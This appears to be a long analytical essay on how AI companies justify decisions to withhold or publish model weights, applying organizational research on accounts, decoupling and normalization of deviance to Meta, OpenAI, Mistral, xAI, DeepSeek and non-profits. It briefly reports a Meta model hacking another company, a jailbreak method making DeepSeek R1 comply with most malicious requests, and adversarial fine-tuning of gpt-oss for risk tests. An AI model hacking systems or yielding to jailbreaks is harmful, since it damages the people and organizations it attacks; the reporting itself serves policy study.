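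Smith and Asher pointed out in *Organizational accounts* that organizations give accounts too. OpenAI had to account for withholding GPT-2 because it had promised openness. A firm that had never published its software would have had nothing to explain. OpenAI offered a justification, taking responsibility for the decision and arguing that it was prudent. Anthropic's explanation for disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was closer to an excuse, because the company disagreed with the decision and cited a government order. Outsiders can check whether a government gave an order more easily than they can check a justification that rests on a prediction of harm.

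Scott and Lyman also noticed that people do not ask for accounts of routine behavior. A company may therefore stop giving a reason because the practice has become normal, even if it still believes the reason. This could be why most of the ten large developers that Bommasani and colleagues studied did not explain certain release decisions, although secrecy would also explain this. Excuses also become less believable with repetition, as when someone blames traffic for being late every week. A company that describes every new model as too dangerous to publish should expect similar doubt, even if it is right each time.

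When a practice stays controversial, its defenders tend to justify it. *Public accounts* analyzed letters to newspapers about sports teams' use of Native American symbols and found that defenders mostly justified the practice by denying that it did any harm, claiming that it brought benefits, appealing to authority or rejecting the challenge itself. OpenAI used two of these justifications in its 2024 comment to the government, denying harm when it discussed GPT-2 and claiming a benefit when it discussed stopping hackers. A company could have written this whether or not its safety record was good, so the form of an account doesn't show whether it is true.

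### Formal policies and daily practice

A company may also give a reason, and adopt the matching policy, because outsiders expect it to. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations copy the departments, procedures and goals that their society regards as proper, which brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But the procedures often interfere with the work or contradict one another, so organizations let employees' daily work differ from the formal structure.

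Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling and described how organizations maintain it. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look closely at the results. They keep goals vague, or set goals for activities instead of results, as when a hospital aims to treat patients and avoids collecting data on how many it cures. They turn inspection into a ritual. Employees and outsiders cooperate by overlooking irregularities and assuming everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this trust fraudulent and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best under rules that don't fit the task.

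They expected close control to be rarer where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can find fault with a car more easily than with a high school graduate. Judging a language model's safety is more like judging the graduate, because users may find ways to misuse the model that nobody tested. The theory therefore predicts that AI companies will adopt similar new safety reasons and policies at about the same time, when outsiders come to expect them, while their practices continue to differ. Similar statements alone would not confirm this, because companies that learn from the same incident would also start to give similar reasons.

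A gap between a policy and a practice is also different from a gap between a stated reason and a real one. In February 2019, OpenAI said it would withhold the full GPT-2 and then did so, so its policy matched its practice, whatever its motive. The theory is more useful for judging promises about process, such as a commitment to test a model before release or to stop a release if monitoring finds misuse.

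Brunsson (1989) described organizations that face incompatible demands and satisfy some with talk, some with decisions and some with action. He argued that talk in one direction can make action in the opposite direction easier, because it satisfies people who would otherwise object. An AI company that behaved this way would talk more about danger as it released models faster. An increase in both would not prove hypocrisy, because more capable models would give even a sincere company more dangers to discuss and more products to sell.

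Organizations can also carry out a policy faithfully and still miss its purpose, because nobody knows how the policy would achieve it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends. They argued that it had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, as pressure grew on organizations to do what they say. They expected organizations with this gap to develop more complex structures, divert resources from their core goals and keep reforming themselves perpetually.

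OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 may be an example, because the company did what it said it would but could have missed the most skilled groups. If other safety measures are equally hard to evaluate, AI companies will revise their reasons and procedures often, because they can't tell whether the last ones worked. Frequent revision is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Stricter compliance may not help, since uniform rules that outsiders can check leave companies less room to respond to unforeseen dangers.

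### Self-serving explanations in annual reports

Companies' letters to shareholders are useful for testing theories about stated reasons because companies publish them every year, in much the same form, to explain financial results that readers can look up. Researchers have repeatedly found that companies credit good results to their own decisions and blame bad ones on outside conditions, but researchers disagree about why.

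The motivational explanation is that managers want to protect their reputation with investors and their own self-respect. The informational explanation is that they reason from limited information and name the causes that seem most plausible to them. Either would produce the same general pattern, much as updating and reframing can produce the same announcement.

Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, reviewed the dispute. Staw and colleagues (1983) found self-serving explanations in shareholder letters but, contrary to their expectations, a company's performance did not determine which explanations it gave. In the same year, Bettman and Weitz looked for a situation in which the two theories make different predictions. A manager with poor results has more plausible outside causes to name when the whole economy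 does badly than when it does well. In a good economy, a manager looking for plausible causes (the informational theory) should therefore blame outside conditions less, while a manager protecting a reputation (the motivational theory) has more to explain away. They found that companies' explanations of poor results fit the informational theory, while their explanations of good results fit the motivational theory better.

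Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study in Singapore with 94 letters from 1985, a bad year, and 114 from 1994, a good one. He found the same general pattern, and his data supported the informational theory. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, studied public utilities, whose regulators were well placed to notice a misleading excuse. Managers who were consciously trying to create an impression should have been more careful there, but the letters showed the same general pattern. The researchers suggested that managers remember the events before a success differently from those before a failure.

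Other findings suggest that executives choose explanations deliberately to shape how they appear. In 1984 Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of explanations by chief executives at companies with stable and unstable results. Managers of the unstable companies more often accepted responsibility for both good and bad outcomes, and they seemed reluctant to blame outside events. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers lacked real control and wanted to appear to have it. Admitting an error can therefore benefit the person who admits it, which weakens one argument for treating Sutskever's statement that OpenAI had been wrong about openness as a sign of learning.

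Tessarolo and colleagues also studied letters from 49 Brazilian companies in 2002, a bad year, and 2003, a good one. Companies that did poorly in the good year still tried to present a positive image. Successful companies blamed outside conditions for negative effects about as much in the good year as in the bad one. If managers blamed outside conditions only when this was plausible, they should have done so less in the good year. But the sample was small, and the results supported only some of the hypotheses.

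Researchers seldom have independent evidence of what caused a company's results, so they can find a pattern in its explanations without knowing how far those explanations are from the truth. Comparing explanations from good years and bad years is still useful. The equivalent for an AI company would be to compare how often it cites danger for models that outside experts consider dangerous and for models they consider harmless. A company that cites danger equally often for both is probably not responding to evidence about risk.

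Aerts (2001), whose work Tessarolo and colleagues also reviewed, found that companies' explanations changed little from year to year, and attributed this partly to routines and precedents. If AI companies behave similarly, we can learn little about a company's current beliefs from a reason it has repeated for years, and more from a sudden change.

### Pay plans and shareholder value

The annual report studies compared explanations with results, whereas research on decoupling compares a company's declared policy with what it does. Westphal and Zajac (1994) found that many large US companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which tie a chief executive's pay to results over several years, and then made little or no use of them. In related work, they found that some companies said such plans would help them attract and keep good executives, while others said the plans would make executives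 serve shareholders' interests, so the policy alone did not show why a company had adopted it.

Fiss and Zajac found a similar gap in Germany, where companies had traditionally given more weight to employees and banks. Some large German firms said they were committed to shareholder value, which international investors wanted to hear, but did not introduce the practices that went with it. An AI company that starts citing national advantage when governments become important customers might be doing the same, and its practices would be better evidence than its stated reasons.

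In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) observed that research of this kind tends to treat decoupling as calculated deception, for example by powerful chief executives who would lose out if the company carried out a policy. That makes sense when one person controls the company's response. Crilly and colleagues asked what happens when many managers with different views and interests share control.

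### "Faking it" and "muddling through"

The researchers studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries, in groups of two or three matched by industry, size and geographic reach. Each group contained at least one company that consistently carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives. They checked the interviews against company documents and the scores of three rating agencies.

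The companies' statements did not distinguish the two kinds. All 17 published ethical codes, mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, and reported at least partly under the same international guidelines. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow a set of responsible practices but monitor themselves. The one that had not joined was among the best at carrying out its policies. Crilly and colleagues measured practice by examining whether social goals affected performance targets, managers' appraisals, strategic decisions and daily operations.

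They then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied decoupling or implementation. They considered whether companies in an industry could hide what they did, whether outsiders agreed about companies' responsibilities, and whether managers did. They also considered whether managers saw social responsibility as a business opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk. No single condition explained decoupling, but they found four patterns.

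| Pattern | Main conditions | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive decoupling ("faking it") | Concealment is easy; managers disagree and mostly see risk reduction | One each in food, energy and mining |
| Emergent decoupling ("muddling through") | Outsiders disagree; managers disagree; concealment is hard | Two in high technology, one in chemicals |
| Strategic implementation | Concealment is easy; managers see a business opportunity | One each in food and energy |
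| Routine implementation | Outsiders disagree; managers agree | One each in high technology, banking and chemicals |

The companies that were faking it placed social responsibility under communications or corporate relations. The head of compliance at a mining company wanted to do more for safety and the environment but said these were "out of scope" because only financial results counted. At the companies that were muddling through, Crilly and colleagues found little evidence that headquarters meant to deceive. Headquarters left implementation to regional offices and business units, and sometimes knew less than outsiders did. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said that even headquarters staff lacked information about conditions there.

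The same gap between what a company says and what it does can therefore result from deception or confusion, and the company's internal organization helps show which. For an AI company, relevant facts include who supervises the safety staff, whether those staff can delay a launch, and whether the people who write public statements see the test results.

Food and banking are probably the closest of the seven industries to AI, because companies there could easily conceal their practices and outsiders disagreed about what the companies owed society. Of the four companies that Crilly and colleagues studied in those industries, one evaded its policies. Another carried them out because it saw a commercial opportunity, and a third did so because its managers shared a view of the company's responsibilities. The fourth had a mediocre record, but it had adopted its policy only in 2004, and later ratings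 suggested that it was improving. If AI resembles these industries, we cannot tell which AI companies mean what they say by looking at conditions they all share. The fourth company also shows that a gap between policy and practice may be a delay, so a company's conduct in the first months after a new commitment is a poor guide to its intentions.

The food and energy companies in the strategic group kept their promises because they expected to benefit from outsiders' trust, which was valuable since outsiders found it hard to check companies in their industries. A company can therefore carry out a safety policy for commercial reasons, but it may abandon the policy when trust becomes less valuable.

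Each of the four patterns is based on only two or three companies, and the researchers set the thresholds they used to turn interviews into categories. By their measure, the two decoupling patterns accounted for 58% of the decoupling in the sample. The study is therefore better evidence that faking it and muddling through both happen than of how common each is.

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) found something similar to muddling through inside AI companies. They interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at commercial AI laboratories, about involving the public in AI development. The interviewees saw public participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but in practice it was expensive and scattered across each company, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. The study is small and does not concern release decisions, but it suggests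 that staff at AI companies can sincerely hold an ideal that their employers barely put into practice.

### Drift without an intention to mislead

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to explain how organizations come to accept signs of danger. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarize her account and apply it to AI companies. Engineers had seen for years that rocket boosters returned with eroded seals. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff,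 killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people repeatedly violate a safety norm without a disaster until the violation becomes the new norm. She also described structural secrecy, in which an organization's division of labor and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, a tester may write a detailed report that a manager condenses for a director, so that the executive who approves a launch never learns of the tester's doubts.

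These ideas affect how we should interpret conflicts between a company's public statements and its internal evidence. If executives call a model safe while its testers have doubts, the executives may be lying, but they may also not know about the doubts. Even if they know about the tests, they may sincerely believe the model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster. Vaughan contrasted such cases with the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule after weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

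Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the research on such failures and argue that all four are present in AI development. Competition pressures safety staff to justify delays. Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Safety staff may have little influence over launches. And companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

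In its 2024 account of GPT-2's release, OpenAI treated the lack of observed misuse as grounds for confidence, which is a version of the reasoning that Barkett and colleagues warn about. But the theory of normalization describes how standards loosen, and between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI became less willing to publish weights and technical details. The theory better fits companies' growing willingness to offer powerful models through an API.

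Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly conceptual and don't claim to have shown that AI companies are drifting. They leave the empirical work to future studies and warn that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies and the companies have revised their policies, but both facts are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. The paper's three historical cases show how drift happens, but because all three ended in disaster, they don't show how many organizations worked under similar pressure without an accident. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalization in all five industries it covered, including aviation and healthcare. If drift is that widespread, finding it at an AI company would not show that a disaster was likely.

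The paper proposes a way to distinguish learning from normalization. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive over time. To test this, researchers would need a complete history of revisions, including unannounced ones. They would also need events that clearly count as either safety information or competition, unlike the launch of ChatGPT, which was both.

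### Applying the findings to a few young companies

Most of this research concerns large companies, often publicly traded ones, and the studies of annual reports used dozens or hundreds of letters. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A pattern that holds for most companies may not hold for a particular one, so these findings can help an observer form an initial estimate before looking at a decision, but they can't replace evidence about the decision itself.

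The annual report studies probably apply best to AI companies, because they concern explanations directly and researchers found a self-serving pattern in several countries. The pattern may not be universal, which is a reason for caution in applying the findings to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. *The Construction of Reality* (Hooghiemstra, 2003) analyzed 278 shareholder letters for cultural differences, after psychologists had suggested that self-serving bias was more typical of Western than of Eastern societies. AI companies also have more freedom in their explanations than the companies in these studies. Shareholders can compare a letter with the year's profits, but a claim that a model would be dangerous to publish is a forecast, and if the company withholds the model, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

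In the corporate studies, researchers also assume that companies would rather explain away danger and failure. Some AI companies discuss the dangers of their products prominently, and Barkett and colleagues note that this commentary has become part of their commercial identity. A warning that a model is too powerful to release can also advertise the model's power. Research on shareholder letters does not show how often companies exaggerate a danger to look impressive.

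Decoupling is more likely in some AI companies than in others. Meyer and Rowan wrote about organizations such as schools and hospitals, and Crilly and colleagues studied multinationals whose headquarters were far from much of the work. In a small company, the people who announce a policy can see whether their colleagues follow it, so a lasting gap between policy and practice is harder to blame on confusion. As the company grows, muddling through and structural secrecy become more plausible explanations.

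Normalization of deviance is hard to identify in a young industry. NASA had mature procedures, so investigators could see how its conduct had departed from them. AI companies are still writing their safety standards, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a changed standard is a correction or a lapse. Crilly and colleagues could also compare outsiders' opinions of a company with rating agencies' scores, while outsiders assessing AI companies depend largely on tests that the companies design and run.

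Some of these differences will shrink if AI companies sell shares to the public. Aerts (2005) found that listed companies explained a wider range of results than unlisted ones and were more defensive about bad results. If Anthropic goes through with its planned share sale, researchers can compare its explanations from before and after the sale.

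## Open weights compared across companies and business models

In the summer of 2025, Meta and OpenAI changed their positions on open weights in opposite directions. On 30 July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Six days later, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. We would expect the companies to move together if both had been responding to the same evidence about risk, but if business drove their decisions, each should have moved when its own business position changed, which could easily take them in opposite directions.

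OpenAI's history alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its models became more dangerous and more valuable at the same time. Comparing companies may help, since Meta sold advertising, OpenAI sold access to models, and some developers sold nothing. All of them could read the same research on downloadable weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that malicious users had no reason to install a repaired version of an open model. They concluded that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open, at least at first.

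### Meta from the Llama leak to the 2024 letter

Meta announced its first Llama language model on 24 February 2023. It shared the code and training details but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials, under a non-commercial license that it said was meant to prevent misuse. On 3 March someone leaked the weights. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, but on 18 July it let the public download the next version, Llama 2.

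In less than five months, Meta had gone from restricting a model to prevent misuse to publishing a better one. It now argued that a model would become safer if many developers tested it, and mentioned that more than 100,000 people had asked for access to the first Llama. Meta based its public case on demand and the general benefits of openness, not on a study of the leak. Still, the leak had given Meta a chance to learn what people did with unrestricted weights, and the absence of an obvious disaster could have reassured it.

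The Llama 2 license also protected Meta's business. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. The user limit does little to stop criminals or propagandists, but it lets Meta keep the model from a few large rivals. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use.

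Zuckerberg gave his fullest defense of openness in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He wrote that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make AI safer, partly because large institutions could run the same models that attackers use, with more computing power. He also gave commercial reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so he wrote that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

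Zuckerberg had told investors much the same. In April 2023 he said that Meta did not sell cloud computing and would benefit if the industry standardized on its tools. In February 2024 he added that outside developers made Meta's models cheaper to run and that openness helped it recruit. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports critics' argument that Meta had started late and was trying to disrupt the market with a powerful free model. Time observed that the strategy put Meta's competitors under financial pressure.

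Zuckerberg's remark about revenue implies that Meta would become less open once it sold access to its models, because releasing them openly could then reduce its revenue.

### The economics of giving a model away

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A company that sells one benefits when the other is cheap, and may even give the other away. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002 to explain why large technology companies were paying for free software.

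Suppose that customers need both a model and an application that runs on it, and that copies of each cost nothing to make. The number of buyers depends on the combined price:

buyers = 100 − (price of model + price of application)

If separate companies sell the two products and each sets its most profitable price, each charges about 33.3. About 33.3 customers buy, and each company earns about 1,111. Suppose the application company then builds an equally good model and gives it away. It can raise the price of its application to 50, and because the combined price still falls, 50 customers buy and it earns 2,500. Giving the model away is profitable as long as building it costs less than the difference, about 1,389. The company that sells only a model can no longer charge for it.

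This explains why Nvidia, which sells the processors that models run on, publishes open models, and why Alibaba, which rents out cloud computing, has done so too. Research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones, which leaves customers more to spend on what they buy alongside the model.

Meta fits the example less well. People do not need Llama to use Instagram, so a free model does not directly raise demand for the advertising space that Meta sells. Meta gained mostly indirectly, through cheaper tools, easier hiring and less dependence on a supplier, and it gave up almost no sales. Such gains can justify openness while a model is cheap to build or behind its rivals, but they are less likely to do so once the company spends tens of billions of dollars on AI and expects customers to pay for it.

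### Meta's caution in 2025 and its closed model in 2026

Meta's position changed in the spring of 2025. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers, and Zuckerberg later admitted that Meta had been "off the trajectory", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

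In his 30 July letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He told investors the same day that his thinking had not changed much. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. He then repeated the safety concern, which was the only reason given in the letter.

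Zuckerberg had raised a similar concern in an April 2024 podcast, when he said that Meta would stop opening its models if their abilities changed in kind and openness became irresponsible. This counts in favor of updating, because he stated the condition before he had an obvious commercial reason to use it. But his July 2025 warning concerned a future technology, and he did not claim that any Meta model had met the condition. Meta's models had also just fallen behind those of its rivals.

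On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, and kept its weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy and reported a 6% rise in the company's shares, though investors may have been responding to the model's quality. Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

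Twenty days later, Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which describes tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Without safeguards, the model scored well enough that Meta could not rule out a material contribution, so it rated the model "high risk" in this area. Meta rated the risk acceptable after training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for people who kept trying or whose behavior looked suspicious over a long period. Neither safeguard would be secure once the weights were public.

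These results gave Meta a specific safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed, which it had lacked in July 2025. But the researchers also tested three unnamed open models on the steps most likely to stop an attacker. One did about as well as Muse Spark, scoring 56.3 against Muse Spark's 50.0 on biological threats, 53.3 against 66.7 on chemical ones, and the same 92.0 on carrying out a plan. If a comparable model was already available for download, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added less danger than its "high risk" rating suggests.

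Meta's business had also changed in a way that bears on Zuckerberg's 2024 remark. Later in 2026, Meta was selling paid plans for a coding product and API access to an image model at one cent per image. It charged less than its peers for the updated Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that advertising revenue allows Meta to subsidize such prices, which are harder to match for companies that depend on API fees and subscriptions. So when Meta closed its best model, it was finding new risks in its own tests, but it was also preparing to charge for access, as the prediction based on its business model had suggested.

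### The return to open weights

Meta changed course again four months later. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Muse Spark 1.2 as the most advanced model Meta offered at the time. Zuckerberg argued in an essay Meta published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, that safety depends on a balance of power. He wrote that one person with sole access to a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that defenders would use such systems to repair their own if everyone had one. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

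Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. A company responding only to evidence of danger would probably have become more cautious after such an incident. Zuckerberg did cite recent evidence for his view, saying that Hugging Face and others had used open models to repair weaknesses after security incidents. But he had already made the general argument that open models help defenders in 2024, before these incidents.

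His argument about biological weapons is weaker. He wrote that attackers had long been able to make harmful compounds but rarely had, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. In that passage he did not mention that his own researchers had rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards. Waiting for such examples is more reasonable for a model on a company's own servers than for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

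Zuckerberg also changed his view of how much a lead matters. In 2024 he justified publishing Meta's best model by arguing that AI was so competitive that opening a model gave away no great advantage. In 2026 he again described AI as extremely competitive, but opposed government delays to American releases on the grounds that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". That argument is equally a reason for a company to keep its best weights to itself. Similarly, the Llama 2 license had forbidden developers to train competing models on Llama's output, but now that Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals, Zuckerberg defended the freedom to learn from other companies' models.

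He gave an organizational reason for the timing, saying Meta would resume opening some models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". He did not say that the safety concerns of July 2025 had been resolved. If the new group had been too busy to prepare open releases, that alone could explain the pause, without any concern about risk or revenue. Reporters also suggested commercial explanations. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its models had fallen short. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the release as an attempt to stand apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to business customers, who wanted more control over their models as the cost of running AI rose.

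On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, as it had promised. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. The announcement links to detailed results and promises a full report later, but it does not describe what happened when testers tried to undo the safety training, which is the most important test for a model that anyone can alter. It also advertises that the 816-billion-parameter model can run on two desktop computers. Zuckerberg's concern, mentioned to investors in 2025, that large models were impractical for outsiders was therefore no longer a strong objection.

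By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In September Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions are compatible if "release" includes selling access. Meta seems to use the word that way, since it offers Muse Wonder as a proprietary model. But someone who remembered the 2024 letter might easily have taken Zuckerberg's September remark as a promise of open weights.

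European law may also have encouraged Meta to divide its models in this way. Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the EU's AI Act rewards this division, because the act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements. But the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risks, and it may not cover Muse Spark Open, whose license limits commercial use.

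### OpenAI's move in the other direction

OpenAI had more to lose from open weights than Meta did because it depended on subscriptions and API fees. It began to reconsider withholding its weights after DeepSeek published those of its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could use it for free. On 31 January, in a Reddit question-and-answer session, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been on the "wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority.

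Altman's remark came eleven days after R1's release, and he cited no new finding that open weights were safer than OpenAI had believed. Sutskever, who defended secrecy in 2023, left in 2024, so part of the change may reflect who was speaking for the company. But R1 also changed the risk itself, because publishing a model adds less danger once people can download another of similar strength. A rival's release can therefore threaten a company's business and also give it a sound safety argument for changing its position.

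In March OpenAI announced that it would release an open model within months, but it postponed the release twice that summer. In June Altman said that the researchers had made an unexpected discovery and needed more time. In July he said that OpenAI had to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* records the second delay as indefinite.

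OpenAI's safety explanation for the July delay is a little more believable because the company gave a different reason in June, so it was evidently willing to announce a delay without citing safety. However, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open model, on the day of the second delay, and OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model. OpenAI's actions during the delay are therefore more informative than its announcement.

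OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, under a license that allowed almost any use. It also published a study of the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the larger one. Its researchers trained the model to be dangerous. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems related to creating a threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into computer systems. They then compared these altered versions with other models.

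The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss only slightly increased what was possible in biology. OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release the models. The test was close to what Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023, which was that developers assess how people might train a model further for misuse. It was also better evidence than OpenAI had offered for any earlier change of policy, because it addressed the specific danger of open weights and could in principle have given the company a reason not to release the models.

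The study has two weaknesses. OpenAI set the threshold for danger and ran the tests itself, although outside experts reviewed the work. The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass whenever another company releases a stronger one, so if every developer relies on it, the danger from open models can rise in steps that each look small.

The release also suited OpenAI's business. The open models were weaker than the ones it sold, so they did little to reduce its sales. They also gave OpenAI something to offer customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines and might otherwise have chosen a Chinese one. Altman presented the open models as a way to build on American technology and democratic values. Nolan reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google, still generally kept its most advanced weights private.

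### Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek

The French company Mistral AI, founded in 2023, released its first model with open weights that September and said that openness would counter censorship, bias and the control of AI by a few companies. It also planned from the start to sell specialized versions. In February 2024 it launched a much stronger model, Mistral Large, only through paid services, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. The young company needed revenue, and Mistral Large was its most valuable product yet. Mistral did not say that it had discovered a new danger in releasing weights.

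Mistral later returned to open releases. After Chinese developers had come to lead in open models, it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under a license that allows commercial use. According to Kitson, it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026 to challenge Chinese dominance in open models. If rising danger had been the deciding factor, a company that closed its best model in 2024 should have been less willing to open a far more capable one in 2026. Competition explains the sequence better, although Mistral might reply that stronger open models from China had already reduced the danger that its own release would add.

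Elon Musk's company xAI had a different reason to open a model. On 29 February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, complaining among other things that it had abandoned openness. The lawsuit made it awkward for xAI to keep its own model, Grok, closed. On 11 March he announced that xAI would open Grok, and six days later it published the weights of Grok-1. Grok-1 was not among the leading models, so xAI gave up little by releasing it.

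In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 while already selling Grok 4, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. A company that opens a model after replacing it is protecting its sales, since the old model's abilities have not changed. The delay may still have some safety value, because it gives others time to observe the model in use and prepare for what it can do.

A Chinese hedge fund owns DeepSeek, so the company has depended less than most on income from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the advantage of closed technology was temporary and that publishing attracted talented people. He described openness as more a matter of culture than of commerce, and did not present it mainly as a judgment about risk.

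DeepSeek also kept publishing weights after unfavorable evidence about misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center was also responsible for promoting American AI, so it was not a neutral judge, but the difference was large. DeepSeek released another open model that December, and in August 2026 Nolan still named it, with Moonshot, among the Chinese open-model developers closest to American companies. DeepSeek's continued releases suggest that evidence about misuse did not determine its policy, but they do not show that commerce did, because prestige and national policy could have had the same effect.

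### Developers without sales to protect

If safety reasons for withholding weights were only a cover for commercial interests, developers with nothing to sell would never withhold weights for safety. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group formed in 2020, had no API income to influence its decision. It set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 while OpenAI was selling access to the original. It had seen the same public evidence as OpenAI but reached the opposite conclusion about releasing weights, arguing that large companies could build such models anyway and that independent safety researchers needed one to study. It published the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June 2021 and a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022.

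EleutherAI responded to later evidence about risk by changing how it built an open model, which it still released. In August 2025 its researchers and the UK government's AI Security Institute published experiments in which they removed texts about dangerous biology before training a model. The model lacked knowledge of the subject even after they trained it on up to 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. A commercial company that wanted to sell access would have had less reason to look for this solution.

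The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its OLMo models from February 2024 with their weights, training data and code, so that scientists could study how such models work. BigScience, the research community behind BLOOM, was more cautious and in 2022 released the model under a license that prohibited a list of harmful uses. It had no sales to protect and adopted the restriction out of concern about misuse, though a license cannot physically prevent misuse.

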